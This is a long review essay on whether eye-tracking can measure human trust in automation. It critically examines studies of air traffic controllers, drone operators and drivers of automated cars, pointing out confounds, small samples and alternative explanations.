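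The replayed scenario lasted about eight minutes. A Boeing 737 and a Boeing 777 were approaching each other at right angles at the same altitude and would come too close after about five and a half minutes. Two other aircraft, one 1,000 feet above and one 1,000 feet below, made it harder to solve the conflict by climbing or descending.

An eye-tracker recorded where the controller looked, and the researchers marked her gaze with a red circle on a video of the radar screen. Afterwards they asked general questions about how she finds and solves conflicts, partly as practice in describing her work. Then she watched the video and commented on her actions and plans, pausing it whenever she wanted to explain something.

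The researchers listed everything in their notes and transcripts that controllers said they took into account. They merged different terms for the same thing, which left 16 *decision cues*, including altitude, wind and the predicted minimum distance between the aircraft. They assigned each mention of a cue to a stage of the work. For instance, a remark that two aircraft were at the same altitude would count as an altitude cue in detecting the conflict.

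Recorded actions helped to mark the boundaries between stages. Switching on the tool that measures predicted separation showed that the controller had detected a conflict, and her radio instruction to the pilot showed that she had begun carrying out a solution. Combining speech with a log in this way is useful because the coder does not have to judge from the words alone which stage a comment belongs to.

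The thirteen controllers mentioned six kinds of information in detecting the conflict, eleven in looking for a solution and two in monitoring the result. Twelve mentioned altitude as a cue for detecting conflicts, and twelve mentioned predicted minimum distance when considering solutions. They varied much more in what else they considered. Seven mentioned where an aircraft would start its descent, for example, and four mentioned the wind. Eleven preferred to send an aircraft directly to a later waypoint on its route.

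Meyer and colleagues conclude that looking for a solution is the most demanding stage because it involves the most cues. That is plausible, but the cue count also depends on how much people say, and the researchers note that controllers made more statements when they spent longer analysing the video. The researchers don't report how well independent coders agreed.

Some comments can't be memories of the replayed conflict, because several controllers named one preferred solution for complex traffic and another for simple traffic, and the scenario had only four aircraft. The researchers combined answers to their general questions with comments on the video, so their results mix habits with recollections. This method is reasonable for collecting cues to study later, but not for finding out why a controller rejected a particular advisory.

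### Forgetting and explaining after the event

Controllers have more time to forget what they were thinking when they report it retrospectively rather than concurrently. In the Swedish study, each controller worked through six conflicts in varying order before the debriefing, so she could have handled up to five similar conflicts between the one replayed and her comments on it.

By the time of the replay, the controller knows how things turned out. If the video shows her glancing at an aircraft that later became important, she may describe the glance as part of a plan, even if it was accidental. Meyer and colleagues recognize this risk and suggest that the longer comments reflect the effort of recalling the situation and "finding reasonable explanations for what the video playback shows".

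After a controller rejects an advisory, an experimenter can replay only the seconds before the decision and ask the controller what she was considering. This reduces the risk that she will defend the decision instead of recalling her thinking, which is more likely if she first sees herself pressing "reject". Replaying a short clip straight after each scenario would also leave her less time to forget, but it might make her more critical of the next advisory, as might a question about trust asked between cases.

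### Does seeing one's own gaze improve recall?

Meyer and colleagues did not compare replays with and without the gaze marker, so their study can't show whether the marker helped. Some evidence comes from other tasks. In *Uncovering the Problem-Solving Process* (2005), Tamara van Gog and colleagues had 26 people find faults in simulated electrical circuits and report their thinking in different ways. Participants gave more information about what they had done and how when they watched a replay of their eye movements and their mouse and keyboard actions than when they reported from memory alone, but not significantly more about why.

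This supports using a replay, but the replay showed people's actions as well as their gaze, so the effect can't be attributed to gaze alone. A longer report also doesn't necessarily mean better recall. The finding about reasons is especially relevant to advisories, because the log already records what the controller did and the researcher wants to know why.

Zhiwei Guan and colleagues (2006) checked the accuracy of reports prompted by a replay by comparing what people said with their recorded eye movements. They concluded that people gave a valid account of what they had attended to, with little risk of fabrication. But this check works only if people can't see their gaze while they report. A controller who watches a red circle move to an altitude label and says "here I checked the altitude" may be remembering it or just describing the video. A fairer test would show half the controllers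 the gaze marker and the other half the same video without it, then compare their answers about something the video doesn't show, such as a number they had to write down during the task.

### Speeds issued and trust stated

Controllers can also accept part of an advisory. If the software proposes 283 knots, a controller may tell the pilot to fly 280 because round numbers are easier to say, or 260 because she thinks the advice is wrong. Hunt (2013), in *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude*, used such differences to compare reliance with stated trust.

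Her data came from a simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center, in which retired controllers guided arrivals towards Atlanta. The aircraft had to pass a point near the airport within 20 seconds of their scheduled times. Software predicted how early or late each aircraft would be and, on request, advised a speed. The researchers tested six combinations of error in the software's wind forecasts and deviation from the expected descent. After each 55-minute run, controllers rated eight statements about the automation, including one about its reliability, on a seven-point scale.

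Hunt tested whether the difference between the advised speed and the speed the controller issued was related to the predicted delay. She found a relationship in two of the six conditions, which she interprets as controllers adjusting their reliance as the software's accuracy changed. Their trust ratings were steadier. Positive statements scored about four points higher than negative ones on average, and only one condition had positive ratings that differed clearly from those in most other conditions. Hunt concludes that trust and reliance are related but distinct.

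This fits Lee and See's theory but is weak evidence for it. Only three controllers remained in the analysis, and the degrees of freedom in Hunt's tests of the ratings imply that she treated each controller's answer to each statement as a separate participant. Three controllers' answers to five positive statements were thus counted as fifteen participants, which makes the results look more certain than they are. She also didn't test whether the relationship between delay and speed differed between conditions. The relationship was absent in the condition with the largest errors of both kinds, where one might expect controllers to adjust most.

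The analysis also left out the clearest signs of rejection. Hunt removed three cases as outliers because the issued speed differed from the advised speed by more than 15%. She had to exclude a fourth controller entirely because the controller stopped requesting speed advisories after the second run. This controller later said that the tool had been "jumping all over the place", even when the researchers had introduced no errors. The rating scale covered the automation as a whole, so even this controller's ratings might not have revealed a problem with one tool. The researchers had also told everyone to use the automation for as long as they could, so controllers kept using it partly because they were following instructions.

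### Trust and gaze in heavier traffic

*Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* (Willems and Heiney, 2002) reports a study for the FAA in which sixteen controllers handled light and heavy traffic with paper flight strips, with electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or with a tool that predicted conflicts and let them try out solutions. The controllers worked in two positions. The radar controller separates the aircraft and talks to pilots, while the data controller assists and plans further ahead. The researchers recorded gaze and communications, tested what controllers knew about the traffic, and asked about workload and trust.

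Willems and Heiney found that the data controller looked less at the radar and more at the tool as automation increased, and that controllers trusted the automation more. When traffic increased, the data controller looked more at the radar again, and trust fell. These results are consistent with people looking at a tool because they trust it. However, the radar controller also needed more help in heavy traffic, which drew the data controller away from planning. The data controller could have turned back to the radar for that reason while trusting the tool as much as before.

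Controllers did not understand the traffic better when they looked at the tool more. They were less aware of the situation with full automation in heavy traffic, even though expert observers rated performance higher with more automation where they saw a difference.

Controllers in the FAA study said they trusted automation less when traffic was heavy, whereas controllers in the MUFASA experiment accepted more advisories in heavy traffic. The tools and tasks differed, so the two results don't prove that trust and acceptance would diverge in the same controllers. But an analyst who used acceptance as a measure of trust would conclude from the MUFASA result that heavy traffic makes controllers trust automation more.

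## Drone operators monitoring automated target detection

In the FAA study of air traffic controllers, the data controllers looked more at the automated tool under the conditions in which controllers said they trusted the automation more. Researchers who study drone operators usually expect the opposite. One operator watches video from several drones while software marks possible targets, and an operator who doubts the software should look at the video longer to check it. Kohn and colleagues describe this as the main convention in eye-tracking research, where frequent looks at the area showing the automation's process, task or results indicate less trust, as long as trust is relevant at that moment. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) pooled three experiments and found this pattern for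 trust based on how well the automation performs, but not for trust based on how it works or what it is for.

Both patterns make sense, because people look at a tool to use it and also to check it, and an eye-tracker records both kinds of look the same way.

### Six video feeds

Lu and Sarter (2019) tested whether gaze could serve as a continuous measure of trust. Their participants monitored six video feeds in a drone simulation and looked for predefined targets with the help of onboard automation. The automation was either 95% or 50% reliable, and the researchers either disclosed its reliability or did not. They recorded eye movements, trust ratings and performance.

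Participants looked at the less reliable automation more often and for longer. Information about reliability could also affect their trust and how they searched. Lu and Sarter conclude that eye-tracking is a very promising tool for inferring trust.

The difference in visits and dwell time is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because less reliable automation also gives the operator more errors to correct. Suppose the software judges 40 possible targets, and the operator must look for four seconds to find and correct each error. At 95% reliability, the software makes two errors, which take 8 seconds to find and correct. At 50%, it makes 20, which take 80 seconds. The operator's dwell time would rise by 72 seconds even if her trust stayed the same.

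Telling people how reliable the automation is provides a better test because it changes what they believe without changing how many errors the automation makes. If people who know the reliability scan differently from people who don't, extra correction work can't be the whole reason. However, they may have taken the information as a hint to be careful.

Disclosure affected mean *saccade amplitude*, the average size of the eye's jumps in degrees. Unlike dwell time, which measures how long people looked at a feed, it measures how widely they searched. On a screen 70 cm away, a jump of 3 cm within one feed is about 2.5 degrees, and a jump of 20 cm to the next feed is about 16 degrees. The mean is about 3.8 degrees if one jump in ten goes to another feed, and about 5.1 if two in ten do. A larger mean may therefore show only that the person switched feeds more often, which could reflect distrust,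 a habit of scanning or time pressure. Kohn and colleagues report that measures based on the location and pattern of saccades have given inconsistent results.

*In the user's eyes we find trust* (Dechant, Lukashova-Sanz and Wahl, 2023) proposes an experiment that would remove the extra correction work. A player and a robot arm each sort spoiled sweets from their own half of a box, and the player can't reach the robot's half. The robot makes errors in 20% of trials in one condition and 70% in the other, and the player rates trust after every trial. The researchers predict that low trust will lead to longer looks at the robot, more switching between the two halves and a more spread-out gaze. Because players can't correct the robot, they would not be looking at it longer to fix its errors, though they might do so because mistakes are more interesting to watch.

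### Trust between questionnaires

A questionnaire at the end of a session gives one trust score for the whole session. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) treats that score as the sum of many small adjustments. Failures affected trust more than successes did, but the automation's overall reliability did not significantly change the adjustments. People ended with lower trust in less reliable automation because it failed more often.

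Two operators can therefore finish with the same trust after quite different sessions. Suppose trust starts at 60 out of 100, rises by 1 after each success and falls by 6 after each failure. Both operators see nine successes and one failure, so both finish at 63. If one sees the failure first and the other sees it last, their trust differs by seven points for almost the whole session. The final rating would not show which operator was more likely to have accepted a wrong advisory halfway through.

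Researchers can ask operators about their trust more often. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses data from a surveillance task with four drones that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, in which participants rated their trust after every trial. Frequent ratings suit a task already divided into short trials, but an operator watching continuous video would have to stop watching for each question, and the question might prompt her to check the automation.

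An eye-tracker records continuously without interrupting the operator. If an operator visits a feed four times a minute before a failure and eight times a minute afterwards, the researcher can see when the change began and how long it lasted. However, counts over short periods are noisy. If visits occur randomly and average five a minute, the count will commonly vary by about two either way (the square root of five), so a single minute with seven visits is weak evidence of a change. The researcher has to find a large change, wait for it to persist, or average over many people.

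Even a clear change in gaze shows only that something made the operator look elsewhere. To interpret it as a change in trust, researchers need trust ratings from the same period.

### Moving the automation away from the video

Rogers and Khasawneh (2019), in *Understanding Reliance and Trust in Decision Aids for UAV Target Identification*, collected such ratings every two minutes. They also put the automation's cues in a separate part of the display. In an earlier version of Lu and Sarter's task, they explain, the automation was in the same area of interest as the video that participants searched, so a fixation there could mean that a person was reading the software's mark or searching for a target without its help.

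Thirty students searched for red dots during 20-minute missions. They could scan the drones' surroundings with a joystick or watch for the automation's cues. The automation found 90% of the targets for one group and 50% for the other. The researchers told the first group that their drones had new sensors and the second that the sensors were old or worn out.

The published results are preliminary and cover only missions with four drones. Participants with the less reliable automation gave lower trust ratings and looked at the drone video for longer, which suggests that they did more of the searching themselves. Rogers and Khasawneh report moderate correlations between trust and reliance. They note that the large search area and the joystick may also have contributed to the long looks at the video.

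This layout makes it easier to tell why a person looked somewhere, but it also shows that the standard convention depends on where the researcher draws the areas of interest. More time on the video meant less reliance on the automation, while more time on the separate cues could have meant more, because a person would look there to follow them. A researcher who labelled both areas "automation" and added their viewing times together might have found no difference.

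Everyone in the experiment received a hint that matched the automation's real reliability, so the results can't show whether people looked longer at the video because of the hint or because they had seen the automation fail.

### Three displays of unequal reliability

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) tested whether people would look more at the least reliable of several displays they were monitoring at the same time. Ninety-six participants supervised automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, under high and low workload. They had to notice when the automation missed a target or marked something that was not a target.

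Participants spread their gaze about equally over the three displays throughout the experiment. They detected failures about equally well at each level of reliability, but less well under high workload. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people monitoring several automated displays have *system-wide trust* by default, meaning that they trust the displays as one system instead of judging each separately.

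If an operator divides her attention equally among the displays, most of the errors she misses will be on the least reliable one. Suppose the automation makes 100 judgements on each of three displays, with 30, 15 and 5 errors, and she misses 40% of the errors on each. She will miss 12 errors on the least reliable display and 2 on the most reliable.

Participants overlooked about 2.5 times as many automation misses as false alarms. A false alarm puts a mark on the screen for the operator to check. A missed target has no mark, so the operator has to find it by searching video that the software has implicitly classified as clear. Two operators with the same dwell time on a feed may therefore be doing different work. One could spend that time checking marks and catch every false alarm, while the other searches the unmarked areas and catches more misses.

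### Could people tell the displays apart?

The least reliable automation was wrong ten times as often as the most reliable in Lu and Sarter's experiment (50% compared with 5%), and six times as often in the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues (30% compared with 5%). This difference in range probably doesn't by itself explain why gaze followed reliability in one experiment and not in the other. Under the simple rule described earlier for rare failures, an operator should look at a source in proportion to the square root of its failure rate. If the displays make judgements equally often and their errors are equally harmful, she should still look at the 70% reliable display about 2.4 times as often as the 95% reliable one.

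But an operator can follow this rule only if she knows which display is worse. Unless someone tells her, she has to learn it from the errors she sees. The last column of the table gives a rough idea of how long that takes. It shows how many judgements she would have to see from each source before the expected difference between their error rates is twice its standard error, assuming she recognizes every error.

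| Reliabilities compared | Looks at the worse source for each look at the better one | Judgements needed from each source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 95% | 3.2 | 6 |
| 70% and 95% | 2.4 | 17 |
| 70% and 85% | 1.4 | 60 |
| 85% and 95% | 1.7 | 70 |

An operator would notice the difference in reliability that Lu and Sarter used after a handful of judgements, but could easily confuse 70% with 85% for much of a session. In practice, she would need longer than the times in the table because people overlook many of the errors, especially misses. Telling operators the reliability removes the need to learn it, and Rogers and Khasawneh gave everyone a strong hint about their drones' sensors.

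A reliability of 50% may also lead operators to change their method. If half of a yes-or-no detector's judgements are wrong and targets are as common as non-targets, it is no better than tossing a coin, so an operator may as well ignore it and search the video herself. At 70% she still gains from using it, so there is less reason for a sudden change in her gaze.

An operator also has more to gain from choosing where to look when she has more displays. Scanning evenly means she doesn't have to remember which display is worst, but each one gets only a sixth of her time when there are six, compared with a third when there are three.

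Workload can change both gaze and trust. Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) had students do a manual tracking task while a 70% reliable signalling system helped them with a monitoring task. The students trusted the system less when the tracking was harder. Sato and colleagues (2020) later found that heavier workload lowered trust in the automation's performance only when people perceived high risk. A harder task also leaves less time to look at anything else, so an operator could look at the automation less while also trusting it less. A researcher who followed the usual convention of treating less looking as more trust would then misinterpret her gaze. *Eye-tracking analysis to assess the mental load of unmanned aerial system operators* (Russo, Cardoso Junior and Villani, 2025) reviews research that uses drone operators' eye movements to measure how hard they are working. To interpret the same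 movements as evidence of trust, a researcher has to keep workload constant or measure it separately.

### Do operators trust the system as a whole?

Foroughi and colleagues base their conclusion about system-wide trust on gaze and performance, but those results have at least two other explanations. Participants may not have learned that the displays differed, or they may have known and still scanned evenly because an even scan is easy to keep up while busy.

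Comparison with the other drone experiments doesn't establish whether trust is system-wide. Rogers and Khasawneh tested each participant at only one level of reliability. A person who trusts four unreliable drones equally will still trust them less than another person trusts four reliable ones, so their result is compatible with system-wide trust. Lu and Sarter's result is evidence against system-wide trust only where people distinguished between feeds they were watching at the same time.

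An experimenter could separate the explanations by asking participants after the task to rate how trustworthy each display was and estimate how often it was wrong. If they rated the worst display lower but still looked at all three equally, an even scan would be the better explanation. If their ratings and error estimates were the same for all three, they may not have noticed the difference. The strongest evidence for system-wide trust would come from participants who knew that one display was worse and still rated all three as equally trustworthy.

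Research on pilots supports a weaker version of the idea. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a "pull-down effect", in which trust in one component affects trust in the whole system. But experienced pilots in that study could distinguish reliable drones from unreliable ones. An unreliable drone might therefore reduce an operator's trust in the other drones without making her trust them all equally.

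This weaker version can be written as a weighted average:

trust in a display = w × average reliability of all displays + (1 − w) × reliability of that display

The parameter w ranges from 0, where the operator judges each display separately, to 1, where her trust is fully system-wide. If w is 0.8, her trust in displays that are 70%, 85% and 95% reliable would be about 81%, 84% and 86%. She still distinguishes between the displays, but so little that her gaze might look equally divided among them. An experiment that finds roughly equal gaze therefore can't show that trust is fully system-wide.

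The process-control operators learned to doubt their aid's alarms but not its diagnoses, so they clearly judged the two functions separately. The three displays in the drone experiment, however, all did the same job. People may find it easier to distrust one function of an aid than one of several similar-looking displays.

### One miss and one false alarm in forty minutes

Largely the same team then studied automation that almost never failed. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) asked 73 people to monitor three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors in that time, a miss and a false alarm. Only 34% of participants identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm.

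This agrees with the earlier experiment, but each figure comes from a single event. One target may have been harder to see than the other, or participants may have been more alert during one of the errors. The experiment is better evidence that many people overlook a rare failure than of how much harder misses are to catch.

Participants who missed the failures trusted the automation more afterwards, and those who detected them trusted it less. Those who missed them had good reason to trust it more, because as far as they knew, it had been right every time. Their increased trust is therefore not evidence that high trust caused them to miss the failures. The relevant evidence would be their trust just before each failure.

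Higher trust may also have been well calibrated. Automation that makes two errors in 40 minutes may be more accurate than most people, and an operator who rates it highly is right about its average performance. That operator may still be wrong to stop checking it if one missed target could lead to deaths.

In the eye-tracking data, people who caught the failures looked at the centre feed for longer and shifted their gaze to it more often. Those who identified the false alarm also had a more complex scan pattern during the two minutes centred on the alarm.

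Half of that two-minute period came after the false alarm appeared, so the more complex scan could have resulted from detecting the error. To find out whether a varied scan helps people detect errors, researchers could compare the two groups' scans in the minute before the failure, when neither group had anything to react to.

The movements to the centre feed are also ambiguous. If the feeds are side by side, a person looking from the left one to the right one crosses the centre and may stop there. People who switched feeds more often would then make more transitions to the centre feed, whatever it showed.

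### An aid that responds to missed looks

In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) combined gaze data, performance measures and interviews in a larger simulation. Twenty-five students, most with military training, acted as mission commanders protecting a convoy in hostile territory. Each supervised three semi-autonomous drones and their computer-simulated operators, using three wall displays and a touchscreen table. They could hold the convoy, change its route or move drones to search for missiles.

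The aid itself included an eye-tracker in front of the main map. The software alerted the commander to an important change, such as the loss of a drone, only if she did not look at the relevant area within three seconds. The alert was a message, a change of colour or a blinking box.

The aid would therefore not help a commander who looked at the right area but missed what the change meant, as airline pilots did with the VNAV ALT label.

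Each student completed one mission with the cues and one without, in varying order. The researchers scored each mission out of 100, with 50% for the convoy's remaining health, 35% for speed and 15% for reporting late strikes. Overall, scores were higher with the cues (p = 0.013), but the improvement appeared only among students who did the mission without cues first (p < 0.001). Those who started with the cues scored about the same in both missions (p = 0.770).

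Practice could produce this pattern even if the cues help. Suppose the cues add c to the score, and having already done one mission adds p. Students who start without cues get both advantages in their second mission, so they score c + p higher with cues than without. Students who start with cues get the practice advantage in the mission without cues, so their difference is c − p. If c − p is about zero, then c and p are about equal. The average of the two differences is still c, which is why the overall comparison can favour the cues.

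That calculation assumes practice helps both groups equally. It may not, because students who started with the cues could have learned from them where to look and carried the habit into the next mission. Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues may help most once people are familiar with the task. They recommend testing separate groups with and without cues to rule out the effect of practice.

The gaze data differed clearly in only one of the four areas the researchers compared, the bar showing the convoy's health. Students looked at it for a median of 19.0 seconds without the cues and 13.2 seconds with them (p = 0.046). Their average fixation on it was also longer without the cues, at 336 milliseconds compared with 301 (p = 0.012). The researchers made sixteen such comparisons, so about one would be expected to have p < 0.05 by chance even if the cues had no effect on gaze.

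Jei and colleagues think that students looked at the bar for longer because the convoy was in worse condition. If so, poor performance led to the longer looks, much as errors by unreliable automation may have led to the extra looks at it. According to the paper's abstract, longer and more frequent fixations on critical areas were associated with worse performance, but the results only compare missions with and without cues and include no such correlation.

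In the near-perfect automation experiment, by contrast, the people who caught the failures looked longer at the centre feed. The two results are compatible because a sensor feed contains the evidence needed to catch an error, while a health bar shows the damage after something has gone wrong. Researchers therefore need to work out what information each area gives the operator before they treat longer looks as good or bad monitoring. *RelEYEance* (2025), software that infers over- and under-reliance from gaze, accordingly uses looks associated with verification.

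After both missions, 88% of the students said they had not noticed the cues. This is surprising because the researchers had designed the messages and flashing boxes to attract attention, and some of the students they quote had clearly used them. One described seeing a message that a drone had been destroyed, checking on the map whether it had been in a critical area, and deciding whether to replace it. Another said that without the messages he might have been late in moving other drones.

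Jei and colleagues suggest that information can influence decisions without people being aware of it, but there are simpler explanations. Students may have read the messages without realizing that they belonged to a special aid, or forgotten them by the time of the interview. Some may have seen few cues because they looked at most changes within three seconds. A researcher could check the gaze record just after each cue appeared. If a student's eyes moved straight to a flashing box and he then reassigned a drone, he very probably noticed the box, whatever he said afterwards.

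The study did not measure trust, and a questionnaire about trust in the aid would have made little sense to most of these students. People who don't know an aid exists can't have an attitude towards it, but it may still affect where they look and what they do.

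## Drivers of automated cars and how closely gaze follows trust

A driver in a highly automated car can do something else while the car steers, looking up now and then to check the road. Each look takes time from the other activity, and the driver has nothing to correct as long as the car drives well. Driving is therefore a cleaner test of the link between gaze and trust than the drone experiments, where people who looked longer at unreliable automation may only have been correcting its mistakes. If people check automation less when they trust it more, the difference should be easiest to find in these drivers.

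### Thirty-five drivers with a side task

Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2016), in *Keep your scanners peeled*, looked for this difference in a driving simulator. While the car drove itself, 35 people worked on a visually demanding task unrelated to driving. An eye-tracker recorded their gaze, and the participants reported their trust in the automation. The researchers distinguished *dispositional* trust, a person's general tendency to trust automation, from *situational* trust, which depends on the circumstances, and *learned* trust, which comes from experience with the system.

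The main gaze measure was *monitoring frequency*, or how often the driver checks the automation. *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019) based its gaze measures on this work. It defines monitoring frequency as the rate at which gaze switches between the road and everything else, and *monitoring ratio* as the share of time spent looking at the road. A driver who looks up ten times a minute for half a second each time has the same monitoring ratio as one who looks up five times for one second, but twice the monitoring frequency.

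Hergeth and colleagues compared all three kinds of trust with gaze and found a consistent relationship overall. People who reported more trust tended to monitor the automation less often during the side task. An increase in trust over the session also went with a decrease in monitoring. The researchers conclude that gaze is a more direct measure of trust than other behaviour, and that with further refinement it might be used to infer a driver's trust.

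The change over the session is useful evidence because it can't be explained only by some people being both trusting and disinclined to look around. But drivers also get used to the simulator and become absorbed in the side task during a session, and either could reduce their monitoring while the car's good record raises their trust.

A consistent relationship between trust and monitoring can also be too weak to predict much about one driver. Suppose the correlation between trust and monitoring frequency is −0.4, a respectable figure in psychology. Trust would then account for 16% of the variation in monitoring. A researcher who guessed that drivers who monitored less than the median had above-median trust, and vice versa, would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a sample of 35 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.65 to −0.08, so the true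 relationship could be much stronger or almost absent.

Wang's (2018) master's thesis, *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation*, also reports that gaze was negatively associated with trust. One group rode in a simulated car that drove perfectly and the other in one that drove poorly, and participants rated their trust after each phase. As in the drone experiments, though, the automation's mistakes could explain both the distrust and the extra looking, even if trust and gaze were unrelated among people in the same car.

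### Less time on the road, but not clearly fewer looks

Petersen and colleagues obtained a more mixed result from 30 drivers. The simulated car kept its lane and speed on a highway but could not steer around a stopped vehicle. Each driver completed three sessions of about ten minutes and met four stopped vehicles in each, two or three of them in the driver's own lane. Meanwhile, the driver searched for a Q among Os on a touchscreen. Drivers earned a point for every correct answer, lost 15 for getting within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and lost 25 for a collision or emergency stop. The highest scorers won cash.

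The car gave no warning in one session, announced "Stopped vehicle ahead" in another, and in the third added either "No action needed" or "Take control now" to that announcement.

| | No message | Status only | Status and advice | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported trust | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 | 0.02 |
| Share of time looking at the road | 18.0% | 12.0% | 12.5% | 0.025 |
| Switches between road and elsewhere, per second | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
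| Distance from stopped car at lane change | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m | 0.048 |

With either kind of message, drivers trusted the car more and spent less time looking at the road, as the usual convention predicts. Monitoring frequency, which had followed trust in the earlier experiment, fell by 18%. That fall was too small and variable to distinguish from chance, but this doesn't show that frequency stayed the same.

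A rough calculation from the two measures suggests that drivers took shorter looks at the road with the status message, and perhaps fewer of them. If switches in both directions count, the 0.44 switches per second without the message means about 13 looks at the road per minute. Drivers watched the road 18% of the time, so each look lasted about 0.8 seconds. With the message, they took about 11 looks per minute, each lasting about 0.7 seconds.

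It is less clear that they did so because they trusted the car. The announcements did part of the work of watching for stopped vehicles, so a driver could look up less without changing her opinion of the car's driving. Petersen and colleagues also compared average trust and gaze between conditions, which doesn't show whether the drivers who trusted the car most looked at the road least.

Ranking the conditions by lane changes gives a different order from ranking them by gaze. Petersen and colleagues treated waiting longer and getting closer to the obstacle before changing lanes as signs of trust. By that standard, drivers showed the least trust when they heard only the status message, although they had rated the car higher than with no message and looked at the road just as little as when it gave advice. The wording may explain this. After "Stopped vehicle ahead", a driver has to decide at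 once whether to act, while a driver who knows that advice is coming can wait for it.

### Two ways of adding up the evidence

Lee and Gutzwiller (2025) reviewed 22 articles on trust and gaze. About half found that higher trust went with less looking, and the rest found no relation. Sato and colleagues pooled three experiments and found the link only for trust in the automation's performance, not for trust in how it works or what it is for.

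A real but modest relationship would produce an even split between studies that find it and studies that don't. Suppose the true correlation is −0.33 everywhere and every study tests 35 people. Only about half of the studies would find a statistically significant result, and the rest would report no relationship. If there were no relationship at all, only about one study in 22 should find a significant correlation, and it would be as likely to be positive as negative. Half is far more than chance would produce, though journals' preference for positive results may have inflated the share.

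Counting articles gives a small study the same weight as a large one and ignores the size of the correlation. Pooling the data can reveal a correlation that each experiment was too small to detect reliably. The pooled result is therefore compatible with the split among the articles in the review, and neither shows that gaze follows trust closely.

The kind of trust measured may also explain some of the split. Looking at the automation shows a driver how well it is performing at that moment, but almost nothing about how the software works or whether the manufacturer meant well, so a driver with doubts on those points has little reason to look. Questionnaires that mix all three kinds of trust would weaken any measured relationship between trust and gaze. Sorting the 22 articles by the kind of trust their questionnaires covered could test this explanation.

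The pooled analysis also has weaknesses. Sato and colleagues had noticed signs of a negative correlation in their earlier work before analysing it formally, so they may have tested the idea on the same data that suggested it. Their participants were watching an automated system-monitoring task rather than a road. Finding a correlation for one kind of trust but not for two others also doesn't establish that the three correlations differ. With few participants, a correlation of −0.35 might be significant and one of −0.25 not, even though the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

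### Four reasons to look at the road

A loose relationship is what one would expect if trust is only one of several things that move the eyes. Christopher Wickens, one of the researchers in the experiment with Boeing 747-400 pilots, developed a model of these influences with colleagues. They call it SEEV, after its four terms. In a simple form:

attention to an area = salience − effort + expectancy + value

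*Salience* is how strongly something catches the eye, as brake lights do. *Effort* is the work of moving the eyes and head, which is greater for a tablet on the driver's lap than for one beside the windscreen. *Expectancy* is how often the driver expects an area to show something new, much like the bandwidth in Senders's sampling rule. *Value* is how much the information matters to what the driver is trying to do. Researchers can weight each term separately.

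Trust has no separate term in the model, but it can affect gaze through expectancy, because a driver who trusts the car expects fewer surprises from its driving. Expectancy also depends on the traffic, however, and the other three terms can change while trust stays the same.

The table shows an example of a driver who divides her attention between the road and a tablet. The scores are invented, the weights are equal, and each area's share of the total score is assumed to equal its share of her looking time.

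| Situation | Road | Tablet | Looking at the road | Trust rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic | 1 − 1 + 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 − 1 + 2 + 2 = 4 | 60% | 5 |
| The traffic thins out | 1 − 1 + 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 | 50% | 5 |
| The traffic stays heavy, but the tablet task now pays a bonus | 6 | 1 − 1 + 2 + 4 = 6 | 50% | 5 |
| The traffic stays heavy, but she comes to trust the car more | 1 − 1 + 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 | 50% | 6 |

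In each of the last three rows, the driver's dwell time on the road over ten minutes falls from six minutes to five, but her trust changes only in the last row. A researcher with only the eye-tracking record could not tell these rows apart, and one who followed the usual convention of reading a change in gaze as a change in trust would be wrong about two of them.

An experimenter can remove the differences in the table by keeping the traffic, the position of the tablet and the payment the same for everybody, but people will still value the same task differently. A competitive driver may look up less for reasons unrelated to trust, which would weaken the correlation between trust and gaze. If people who like gadgets both enjoy the touchscreen and trust automated cars, the correlation would be stronger, or might appear where there otherwise was none.

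Drivers of automated cars may also watch the road for reasons that have little to do with trust. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* reports that drivers looked further along the road when the car steered itself, and followed each point on their path for a shorter time. The researchers suggest that steering helps people predict where the car is about to go, so drivers who aren't steering may have to sample the road more often to compensate. If this hypothesis is right, some of the looking that researchers count as checking on the automation would occur even if the driver trusted the car completely.

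### Disengaged, drowsy or trusting

Drivers may also look around less because they have stopped paying attention, through either disengagement or reduced vigilance. A disengaged person is awake but no longer puts much effort into the task, perhaps because her mind has wandered, while a person with reduced vigilance finds it harder to stay alert. The two are easy to confuse, and Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to tell them apart by their effects on the eyes.

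Twelve volunteers supervised an autopilot on a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes. The readings for altitude, speed, heading and flaps fluctuated slightly all the time. Every 8 to 92 seconds, the autopilot made a larger change to one of them, and the volunteer had to judge whether the change was correct, meaning that it went in the same direction as the previous one.

The researchers assumed that people would disengage during long waits and become less vigilant over the session. They analysed the four seconds before each change, when only the wobble was visible, so nothing on screen could have drawn people's eyes to a particular place.

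| | After a longer wait | Later in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Saccades | Fewer | No clear change |
| Fixations | Fewer and longer | About as many, but shorter |
| Blinks | Slightly fewer | More, and longer |
| Eyelids | No clear change | Narrower, but this varied between people |
| Response to the next change | Slower | No clear change |

The effects of waiting were small. The published estimates imply that people made about 10% fewer saccades after the longest wait (92 seconds) than after the shortest (8 seconds), and responded about a quarter of a second more slowly. Blinking changed more, rising by roughly 60% from the first tenth of the session to the last. When the researchers trained software to predict from eye-tracking data whether a person's next response would be fast or slow, its best accuracy was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

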